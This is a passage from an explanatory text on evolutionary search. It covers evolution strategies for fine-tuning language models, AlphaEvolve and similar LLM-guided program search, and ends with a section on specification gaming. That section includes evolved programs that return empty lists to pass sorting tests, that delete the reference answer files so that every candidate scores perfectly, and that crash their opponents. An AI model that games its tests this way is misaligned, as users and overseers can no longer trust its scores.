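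Noisy scores multiply the number of tests a search needs. Suppose one design is really 1 point better than another, and each test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. After a single test of each, the worse design comes out ahead about 44 per cent of the time. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests, so reducing this to about 2 per cent takes 200 tests of each design. Noise also inflates the winning score. If a hundred equally good designs have one test each, the top score will be about 12.5 points too high on average. A program that stores this score and never repeats the test can keep a lucky design for a long time.

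Simulators have errors that repeated runs can't remove. Engineers call the difference between a design's simulated and real performance the *reality gap*. Selection tends to widen it because the top-scoring designs include those that the simulator overrates. If the simulator's errors and the designs' true quality are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the winner will on average lose half of its apparent advantage when built. To guard against this, the ST5 team added random errors to the simulated wires, and the xenobot team made the simulated muscle contractions irregular. Thompson didn't use a simulator, but his circuit depended on the particular chip and its temperature.

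Some goals have no automatic evaluator. A person can say which of two melodies is better, but at a minute per melody, 20,000 evaluations would take more than eight working weeks, and the listener's judgement would probably drift. Other goals take too long to measure. If the aim were a school curriculum that makes people better informed at age thirty, each generation of the search would take decades. The user can choose something quicker to measure, but the search will then optimise that instead of the original goal.

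### What a gradient adds

Gradient descent gets much more information from each test than evolutionary search does. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and a procedure called *backpropagation* works backwards through the chain to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. For a network with a million parameters, this gives a million slopes, one for each parameter, while an evolutionary test gives a single score. Backpropagation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

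Selection may use even less than the full score. A program that checks only whether a copy is at least as good as its parent gets at most one bit of information from each trial, so it takes at least about 100 trials to find a hidden pattern of 100 bits. The single-parent algorithm takes about 1,000.

An evolution strategy can estimate the slopes from the scores, but the estimate gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error for a landscape that is locally an even slope. In the standard method, for d parameters and N random directions, each tested forwards and backwards,

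average squared error ÷ squared length of the true gradient = (d + 1)/N

With a million parameters and 1,000 directions, the error in the gradient estimate is about 32 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient takes a million directions, or two million evaluations at two per direction. CMA-ES is not a practical alternative, because its covariance matrix would have 500 billion independent entries.

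Gradient descent would do no better on the needle or the deceptive landscape, where the slope is zero or points the wrong way. It also needs a slope that can be calculated, and there is none if the score comes from a physical circuit or counts correct answers, or if the design consists of discrete choices. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to train a language model that calculates only with integers. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies their method to networks whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. An evolution strategy also saves memory, because it only runs the network and doesn't store intermediate results for a backward pass.

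For most of the past decade, this comparison seemed to limit evolution to small networks. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues found that their evolution strategy did about as well as reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots, though it needed more experience. *Reinforcement learning* also works from rewards, but it usually varies a network's actions and uses gradients to make the rewarded ones more likely. In the same year, Such and colleagues trained networks of up to about four million parameters with a genetic algorithm that used only mutation. Language models soon had billions of parameters, and most researchers assumed that evolution could not search such a large space.

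### The return of evolution strategies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it anyway on seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which the developers had already trained by gradient descent. They *fine-tuned* the models, meaning they trained them further for one task, called Countdown. In Countdown, the model gets a few numbers and must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, it could answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

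The program estimated the slope much as Salimans and colleagues had, but with only 30 disturbed copies of the model in each round. It weighted each disturbance by the copy's *z-score*, which is how many standard deviations its score was above or below the average. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, the two most common reinforcement-learning methods for language models. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely.

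Accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points with the evolution strategy, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent with evolution, while neither baseline raised it above 0.5. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. The team tuned the settings for each baseline run but used one fixed setting for evolution, which should have favoured the baselines.

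The advantage over GRPO has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu's code against a different implementation of GRPO, on two small models and four tasks. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the gaps as three to four points, but on Countdown with the Llama model the gap was 22. Both teams tested these two models on Countdown, with these accuracies in per cent (for Qiu's GRPO, the better of two settings):

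| Model | Team | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

For the Llama model, the teams reported nearly the same results for evolution but very different results for GRPO. Much of evolution's original advantage therefore probably came from a weak GRPO baseline, though the teams may also have used different evaluation procedures.

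Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, got a result closer to Qiu's with a newer model of 4 billion parameters. After 300 rounds, evolution was ahead of GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), from Qiu's group, covers models of up to 32 billion parameters and reports that evolution consistently beats reinforcement learning when a model has several attempts at each problem and only one needs to be right. The evidence so far suggests that the two methods are roughly equal on short reasoning tasks.

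Evolution seems to damage a model's other abilities more than GRPO does. Abdi and colleagues tracked one model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while they trained it on Countdown. With evolution, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that one model, one small training set and one outside test can't distinguish general forgetting from overfitting. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn and checked two outside tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the evolved model lost 3.7 points and the GRPO model gained 0.8. On a test of following instructions, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. These results make the forgetting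 more credible, but they also show that it does not affect every ability.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

Qiu and colleagues contrast their population of 30 with populations of 10,000 or more in earlier work on much smaller networks. They count Salimans and colleagues' paper among that work, although Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in that paper at 1,440. Thirty directions seem far too few for billions of parameters, because by Kaya and Hashemi's formula the error should be thousands of times as long as the gradient.

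The error really is that large, according to Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They split each random disturbance into a part along the gradient, of size u, and a part at right angles to it. On an even slope, a copy's z-score is simply u. The update multiplies each disturbance by its z-score and averages, so the useful part is the average of u², which is 1 whatever the size of the population. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. With a learning rate α, each step on average contains

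- useful movement: α
- sideways movement: α√((d − 1)/N)

For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit in the useful direction.

Hoy and colleagues found the same drift in their trained models. If the sideways steps are a random walk, the total distance after T rounds should be α√(Td/N). With α = 0.00075, T = 100 rounds, d = 4 billion parameters and N = 30 copies, the formula gives about 87, and they measured 87.28. The GRPO model moved 1.00 and performed about as well on the task.

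So much sideways movement would ruin the model if the landscape were steeply curved in most directions. Dailey and colleagues give the expected gain from one step as roughly

gain = αs‖g‖ − α²c/(2N)

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope, c is the curvature added up over all directions, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the scores are noisy or the disturbances are too large. The population size N affects only the second term. Once N is large enough to make that term small, adding more copies achieves almost nothing. In their experiments on small Sudoku puzzles with a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain levelled off at about 30 copies.

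In the same experiments, the fraction of copies that beat their parent fell to about zero partway through training, yet the parent kept improving. Suppose the parent scores 80 and three disturbed copies score 69, 70 and 71. In a space with billions of dimensions, random disturbances all have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers each copy's score by about the same amount, say 10 points. The remaining differences still show that the third direction is better than the first. The program then takes a step about one eleventh as long as a disturbance. The reduction from curvature is proportional to the square of the distance, so it falls from 10 points to less than 0.1, and the small gain along the slope can outweigh it.

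Smaller disturbances produced some copies better than the parent, but training went more slowly because changes in individual answers outweighed the real differences in score. Following only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than using the weighted average. In the team's full Sudoku run, 30 copies each answered 800 problems in every one of 500 rounds, for a total of 12 million answers. The team scored all 800 problems every time to make the effect clear, so a practical run could use fewer. Even so, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists heavy computing needs among the method's main drawbacks.

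Even 30 may be more than necessary. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) got improvements from two pairs of opposite disturbances, as long as the program used the raw differences in score instead of z-scores. With only two pairs, the z-scores are always the same size, one positive and one negative, so a meaningless difference moves the model as far as a large one. Accuracy collapsed in all six of their tests with z-scores and in none without them. However, the smallest model didn't improve on school mathematics either way, so the starting model has to be fairly competent.

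All of this depends on the model's pretraining. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that adjusting a pretrained model along a few directions, each combining many parameters, can tune it about as well as adjusting every parameter. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is one reason small populations work. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) dropped the evolutionary loop. It made thousands of random variations of a model, kept the 50 best, and had them vote on each answer. With equal computing for training, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but each answer takes 50 times as much computing. Part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers.

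Gan and Isola say that good solutions are rare around small or untrained models, like needles in a haystack, but form a thicket around large pretrained ones. A follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), found improved versions for school mathematics near only 12 of 18 models. Where there is a thicket, an evolution strategy's success is weak evidence for the power of evolution, because gradient descent had already done the difficult part of getting the model close to good solutions.

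Training a model from scratch is a harder test of evolutionary search. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, makes large populations practical by building each random change to a weight matrix from two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. With large models and populations, training ran about a hundred times faster than with ordinary random changes. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling error for a matrix of this size. In tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, they improved the method by testing single changes instead of pairs of opposite ones.

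Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train their integer language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer, the more usual type of model, which they trained by gradient descent. This isn't a fair comparison of the methods, because the two models had different designs and the Transformer was trained with a plain form of gradient descent that few people would choose for it. They also report that training from scratch required large populations, which fits the view that 30 copies are enough only because pretraining has already produced a favourable landscape.

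### Conditions that nobody foresaw

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that evolution produces things that can cope with situations nobody anticipated, and that current machine learning mostly doesn't. They borrow the term *Knightian uncertainty* from economics, where it means uncertainty to which no one can assign probabilities, because the possible events are themselves unknown. Zebra mussels, for example, travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast water in the late 1980s. Although they had never lived there before, they spread rapidly and blocked water pipes. Lehman and colleagues doubt that a self-driving system trained only in the United States could cope with driving in Britain, although human drivers do.

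Their explanation is that machine learning usually works by *anticipate-and-train*. Developers collect the situations they expect, train one system until it does well on them, and release it. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the world will keep behaving as it did in training, so a system can score better by relying on that assumption. Evolution works by *diversify-and-filter*. It keeps producing different ways to live, each in effect a bet about the future, and unexpected events remove the ones that fail. Organisms are also part of each other's surroundings, so every new adaptation creates new problems for other species. A lineage that has survived many such surprises is more likely than an untested one to survive the next.

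This is a fair criticism of training on a fixed set of problems, but it applies equally to most evolutionary search. Thompson's population evolved on one chip, in a narrow range of temperatures, for about two weeks, and the circuit faltered when he opened the windows. When the ST5 orbit changed, the engineers had to change the fitness function and rerun the search to get a suitable antenna. Each run had a fixed fitness function and stopped when the score was good enough, so both projects were closer to anticipate-and-train. Selection alone evidently doesn't produce the robustness that Lehman and colleagues admire. They attribute it to continual variety, an open-ended space of designs and a world that keeps changing, and accept that other kinds of machine learning could adopt these too.

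The zebra mussel is also a selected example, because people notice the species that block their water pipes and rarely hear of the ones that died in the ballast tank. With enough variety, diversify-and-filter will probably leave some survivors, but it can't guarantee that any particular organism will be among them, and a great many will fail. That may be acceptable for simulated designs that take little computing to test, but somebody who has to put a single car on the road needs to know beforehand whether that car will cope.

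## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

Random mutations cost almost nothing to make, but nearly all the tests are wasted. When a language model writes the variations, each costs between a few cents and a few dollars, but far more of them are worth testing. In a circle-packing run from September 2026, eight of the model's fourteen attempts beat the best program so far.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

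Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) showed that a language model could take over mutation. It left most of a program fixed and evolved one short function inside it. One problem was to find large *cap sets*, collections of points on a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The fixed part of the program built the set one point at a time, and the evolved function determined which point to try next. FunSearch kept its programs in separate groups, called islands, and from time to time it emptied the worst islands and restocked them with programs from the others. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports that one problem took two million programs and cost $800 to $1,400 in computing.

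AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole programs. One of its test problems was to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The steps are roughly these:

1. The user writes a description of the problem in ordinary language, a starting program (usually a naive one) and an evaluator. Here the evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair of circles, then adds up the radii.
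2. AlphaEvolve stores the starting program and its score in a database.
3. It builds a prompt from the description and some of the better programs in the database.
4. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change to the code.
5. AlphaEvolve makes the change, runs the new program and has the evaluator score the result.
6. It adds the program to the database if it is correct and scores well, and returns to step 3.

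The database is the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps it varied with islands or with MAP-Elites, which can sort programs by length and complexity, for example. The genotype is the program's text, and the phenotype is its output when run. Genetic programming needed trees to keep its programs valid, but a language model can edit ordinary code directly because it was trained on a huge amount of working code.

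AlphaEvolve does not change the language model's parameters during a run, so anything found in one round can reach the next only through the database and the prompt.

### What AlphaEvolve found, and compared with what

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 matrices, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. A scheme with 48 has the form

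A × B = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + L₄₈(A)R₄₈(B)P₄₈

where each L is a weighted sum of the entries of A, each R is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and each P is a 4 × 4 matrix of weights. Only the products L(A)R(B) count as multiplications. The scheme contains 2,304 weights, and they must satisfy 4,096 equations if it is to work for all matrices. A computer can check this almost instantly, so the problem has an excellent evaluator.

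The language model wrote and revised a search program, which then found the weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the changes to this program took 15 mutations.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) calls the scheme the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" for 56 years, where the setting is matrices of complex numbers. Commenters in a programming forum discussion, *New 4x4 algorithm found*, pointed out that other schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, although one can't use them repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. They also noted that an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. A month after the AlphaEvolve announcement, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic,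 2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* has since reduced the rounding errors.

The saving is modest. When applied repeatedly to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the new scheme takes about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's, and the many additions also take time. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a scheme with 47 or fewer multiplications as an open problem, and warns that someone might solve it by using more computing power, without any mathematical insight.

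AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to Google, the rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise go unused, for instance on a machine that has run out of memory but still has free processors. Google compared the rule with the one it had been using, so the figure doesn't show how the new rule would perform against the best scheduling methods elsewhere.

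Comparisons are clearer in mathematics, because many problems have a published best result. Smith reports that AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75 per cent of more than 50 problems, beat it on about 20 per cent, and did worse on roughly a quarter. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on a larger set of 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They found that formulating the problem well, or mentioning the right theorem in the prompt, could decide whether the search improved a bound or got stuck.

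Outside researchers couldn't use AlphaEvolve when Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported on it in May 2025. Google offered a private preview that December and released it generally to cloud customers in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement, which was later updated. Meanwhile, other groups wrote open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Because anyone can inspect and change the open versions, researchers can test which parts of the method matter.

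### Does the evolution matter?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. *One-shot sampling* requests many independent solutions from the language model and keeps the best. *Sampling in rounds* requests a batch, shows the model a random few of the programs that ran without errors, and requests another batch. Neither method uses the scores until it picks the best program at the end. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the same short prompts and a budget of $20 per problem.

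The team took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Sampling in rounds did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six of them, and one-shot sampling on four. These are five of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference:

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | One-shot | In rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
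| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-competition problems. But the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences.

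AlphaEvolve was far ahead on the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size. Its budget was unknown and probably much larger, so spending may explain part of the gap. Gideoni and colleagues also say that models tend to write down the spheres' positions directly, at least in their first answers, instead of extending known constructions. A search that builds on its own results should do well on a problem like this.

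As with OneMax, accumulating steps helps when a solution needs many of them. If one proposal in twenty contains a useful step and a solution needs five, a search that keeps each step needs about 100 proposals on average, while independent attempts need 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Independent sampling can compete with evolution when the model is good enough to put several steps into one program, because fewer steps then have to be accumulated.

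In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found that the chains are indeed short. They recorded 121 runs of four open systems, with 100 rounds per run. The best program was typically only six generations from the starting program in the mathematical runs and four in the programming-competition runs. Most of the other rounds went into dead-end branches.

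They also used a language model to sort every edit into nine types, and checked a sample against a person's labels. The most common type was changing a number, such as a step size or a limit. Edits that added an outside library, made the program faster or changed its structure were more likely to raise the score. Many of the systems' edits were therefore adjustments for which a language model has no obvious advantage, and which AutoNumerics-Zero left to CMA-ES.

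About 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. A model given only a few past programs can easily propose something the search has already thrown away.

### The search space and the prompt

Gideoni and colleagues found that changing the problem's formulation had a larger effect. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods they ran had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The team then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. This improvement from 0.3523 was about twenty times what any of them had achieved before, and it came from a mathematician's decision about where to search.

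Hints in the prompt matter too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, recommends particular optimisation routines and suggests putting larger circles in the middle. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little more than the problem. Three runs per prompt are too few to measure the effect, but when two systems are compared using different prompts, the hints may account for the difference in their results.

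These choices can take experts a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who used AlphaEvolve over many months, discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and changing the rewards until the search produced valid solutions. The ST5 engineers did the same kind of work when they added terms to their fitness function. A language model makes a search easier to start because the user can describe the problem in words, but someone still has to work out what to ask for.

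### A genetic algorithm in the same search space

One way to isolate the language model's contribution is to replace it with random mutation and keep everything else the same. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*. The IBM team was looking for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect the information in k ideal quantum bits, or qubits, by spreading it over n physical ones. A code's *distance*, d, is the smallest number of physical qubits an error must affect to change the stored information undetectably. A code can correct errors on up to (d − 1)/2 qubits, rounded down.

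The candidates were Python programs that generate codes of several sizes. The team compared methods by a simple total, the highest k found at each of eight settings, added together:

| Method | Codes tested | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program, written by hand | 21,962 | 276 |
| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm on the same kind of program | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
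| Language model, second campaign | 15,690 | 464 |
| Language model, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |

The plain genetic algorithm scored 47 per cent higher than the language model's first campaign, with a fifteenth as many tests. It scored more than twice as much as the second campaign, which used a similar number of tests to the genetic algorithm.

However, the genetic algorithm's codes were useless because they all had a distance d of 2 or less, which is too small to correct even one error. A common figure of merit for these codes is kd²/n. The genetic algorithm reached the highest possible k, which is n/2, but with d = 2 this gives a merit of only 2 at any size. The language model's programs produced a code with n = 288, k = 16 and d = 12, which has a merit of 8 and can correct five errors. People had already published a code with the same n and a merit of 13.5.

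The comparison still doesn't show that the model's mutations were better. The genetic algorithm's score ignored distance, so useless codes weren't penalised. The language model's score included distance, but the estimates were up to twelve times too high in the early campaigns. Cruz-Benito and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A second genetic algorithm, which worked directly on the numbers that define a code, found codes with distances of 4 to 6 at two settings where the model's programs had failed. The experiment shows that random mutation can be very efficient when the search space is good and the score is quick and exact. To test whether the model is better at finding useful codes, the team would have to run both methods with the same score, including a reliable measure of distance.

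The model did make a kind of change that the genetic algorithm couldn't. The genetic algorithm could alter numbers and loop limits, and copy, delete, splice or reorder blocks of program code. The best code found so far had a formula that kept its two variables apart, and the language model identified this pattern and wrote a new routine that always followed it. The routine raised the score by 40 per cent. It produced codes from a family that specialists already knew but the prompt hadn't mentioned. But exact calculations later showed that every code the team found in this family had a distance of only 2 or 4.

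### Ten records for $27.72

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports the success that used the fewest resources. Packomania, a website that has collected the best known circle packings since 1998, keeps a table for circles of different sizes in a square. Running overnight on a home computer, Sander's system beat ten of the table's records, for between 101 and 114 circles, by 2.4 to 5.4 per cent. The website accepted all ten new packings.

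The system is the single-parent algorithm with a language model in place of random bit flips. In each round the model, Claude Fable 5.1, receives the current best program, a table of results and the last twelve ideas, and writes a complete new program. The system keeps the new program if its total score is higher. It stopped after fourteen rounds, when spending was just under Sander's $30 limit.

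The starting program, which used standard optimisation routines from many random starting points, had beaten all ten records before the system first called the model. The other two targets were smaller packings whose records stood. Over all twelve, the starting program's total was 59.39, and the model's changes raised this to 59.98. The final packings beat the ten old records by a combined 2.59, so the starting program accounts for roughly three quarters of the margin. The records were evidently easy to beat, perhaps because few people had tried hard to improve them.

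The remaining improvement is still evidence about the model, because a mutation that changed characters at random would hardly ever have produced a program that ran, let alone a better one. Nearly all of this improvement came in the first five rounds, for about $5. The other nine rounds cost almost $23 and added only 0.02. The approach worked less well when Sander tried it on a different kind of optimisation problem, where three quarters of the model's attempts failed to produce usable code.

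Sander calls several of the model's ideas genuine algorithmic innovations, including starting from a hexagonal arrangement, and removing badly placed circles and reinserting them elsewhere. These ideas were new to the program, and some of the details may be entirely new. But hexagonal packing is very old, and other ideas, such as "basin hopping", are established methods. The model's contribution was to choose suitable methods and make them work together.

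### Would reasoning work better than selection?

Smith set out to replace evolution with something closer to how people do science. A language model had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write a program, compare the result with the prediction and revise its hypothesis. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The resulting program scored 0.842, against 0.803 for the standard tool STREME, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and it ran eleven times faster.

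Smith then tested which steps had been responsible, with ten versions of the procedure, about ten runs of each and a plan registered in advance. For comparison he asked the same model for independent one-shot programs and estimated the best score among fifteen of them. On a practice test of 15 artificial cases, these were the average scores after fifteen rounds:

- the full scientific procedure: 0.794
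- the best of fifteen one-shot programs: 0.846
- a minimal prompt, with the problem and the last attempt but no required steps: 0.890

The full procedure used seven to eight times as much text as the fifteen one-shot programs and did worse. Seven of the ten versions did not clearly beat one-shot sampling.

The advantage of the minimal prompt disappeared on 53 sets of real DNA data. The best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best one-shot program 0.876 and the best from the minimal prompt 0.874. A version of CodeEvolve produced the highest score, 0.882. These are the top results among many, so some of the differences are probably due to luck.

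Smith concludes that such systems sample, select and recombine what training has put into the model, and do not reason beyond it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested only one model, GLM-4.7, on one task. The required steps may have distracted that model with long records of its own earlier work, which a stronger model might use better. Still, the result undermines the natural assumption that a search must improve if the system writes down a reason for every change.

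A language model can read detailed feedback on each case and change the part of the program that failed, whereas selection in classical evolution makes no use of such detail. When Smith replaced this feedback with a single score in a simplified version of the procedure, the average of the runs' best results fell from 0.861 to 0.823.

### Is it still optimisation without understanding?

These systems still select candidates only by score, as the antenna search did. But the variation is no longer blind when a model responds to poor results by trying a hexagonal arrangement.

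The language model has a mixed record on the three tests of understanding used for Thompson's circuit. It does best on transfer, because it can take a technique that people developed for one kind of problem and use it in a program for another, whereas the circuits in Thompson's population could transfer only to an almost identical corner of the same chip.

A language model's explanations are harder to judge. Sander's model described the idea behind each program in terms people can follow, but a plausible description may have little to do with why the program works. Smith found that when he only told the model to follow the scientific method, it often wrote its hypothesis after the fact or explained away unexpected results.

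The model's predictions give the clearest evidence, because Smith recorded them. Before each test, the model had to predict a range for the score. In the five versions that kept this step, the true score fell inside the range only 32 to 61 per cent of the time, and in four of the five, most misses were scores below the range. The predictions did not improve during a run, even though the model could read the results of its earlier ones. The model could write good programs but could not reliably predict how well they would score, though other models may do better.

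The model has at least some of the abilities that understanding requires, so it is no longer accurate to say that nothing in the process understands the problem. Most of its relevant knowledge came from people who wrote about packing, coding theory and optimisation. This complicates Koza's A/I ratio. The human contribution now includes a large part of the technical literature, and nobody can say which parts a given proposal used, so the contribution is much harder to list than it was for AutoNumerics-Zero.

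The results can be as hard to understand as before. A person can read the program that searched for the 48-multiplication scheme and see what it does, but the program's output is a table of weights. The table passes an exact test, but neither the program nor the test shows why 48 multiplications are enough.

The search can also tolerate the model's mistakes, because selection removes them. In Sander's run, the rejected ideas included screening candidates with a quick approximate model and rebuilding part of a packing from scratch. Both are respectable techniques and sound at least as promising as the eight ideas that worked. The system separated the ideas that worked from those that didn't by running the programs.

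## Why does evolutionary search satisfy the score instead of the intention?

Sander could trust his evaluator because the sum of the radii was exactly what he wanted to increase. Most users want something harder to measure, such as a robot that walks or a program without bugs, so they choose a score that they expect to rise as designs get closer to that goal. But if a design raises the score without doing what the user wanted, selection copies it as readily as one that works. Researchers call it *specification gaming* or *reward hacking* when a design scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

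Human institutions have the same problem. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) cites a scheme in colonial Hanoi in which the French authorities tried to exterminate rats by paying people for rat tails, and people began to farm rats. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The rat farmers understood the scheme and set out to profit from it. An evolutionary search has no such plan, but it tests so many variations that it will probably find a shortcut if one is easy to reach. The shortcut is often much easier to reach than the real solution. If the real solution needs fifty successive improvements and a shortcut needs two, the search will probably reach the shortcut first. After that, half-finished versions of the real solution lose every comparison with the shortcut.

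### Four flaws and the designs that used them

In 2018 Lehman and colleagues published 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results in digital evolution. In one, Karl Sims describes simulated creatures he evolved in 1994, made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network that applied forces at the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he set fitness to a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, stiff bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

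When a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over the ten-second measurement. Every small increase in height raises the score, whereas walking doesn't raise it until several joints move in the right order. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to fall before the measurement began.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, and it scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order but not whether they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files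 that the candidates could change. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. The comparison gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so all the other candidates got one too.

The third case comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinite board. One student entered an evolved neural network that could choose squares with very large coordinates. It won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. If a program stores every square, a move a million squares away along both axes requires a board of a trillion squares. The score counted wins correctly, but it no longer measured skill at the game once a program could win by crashing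 its opponent.

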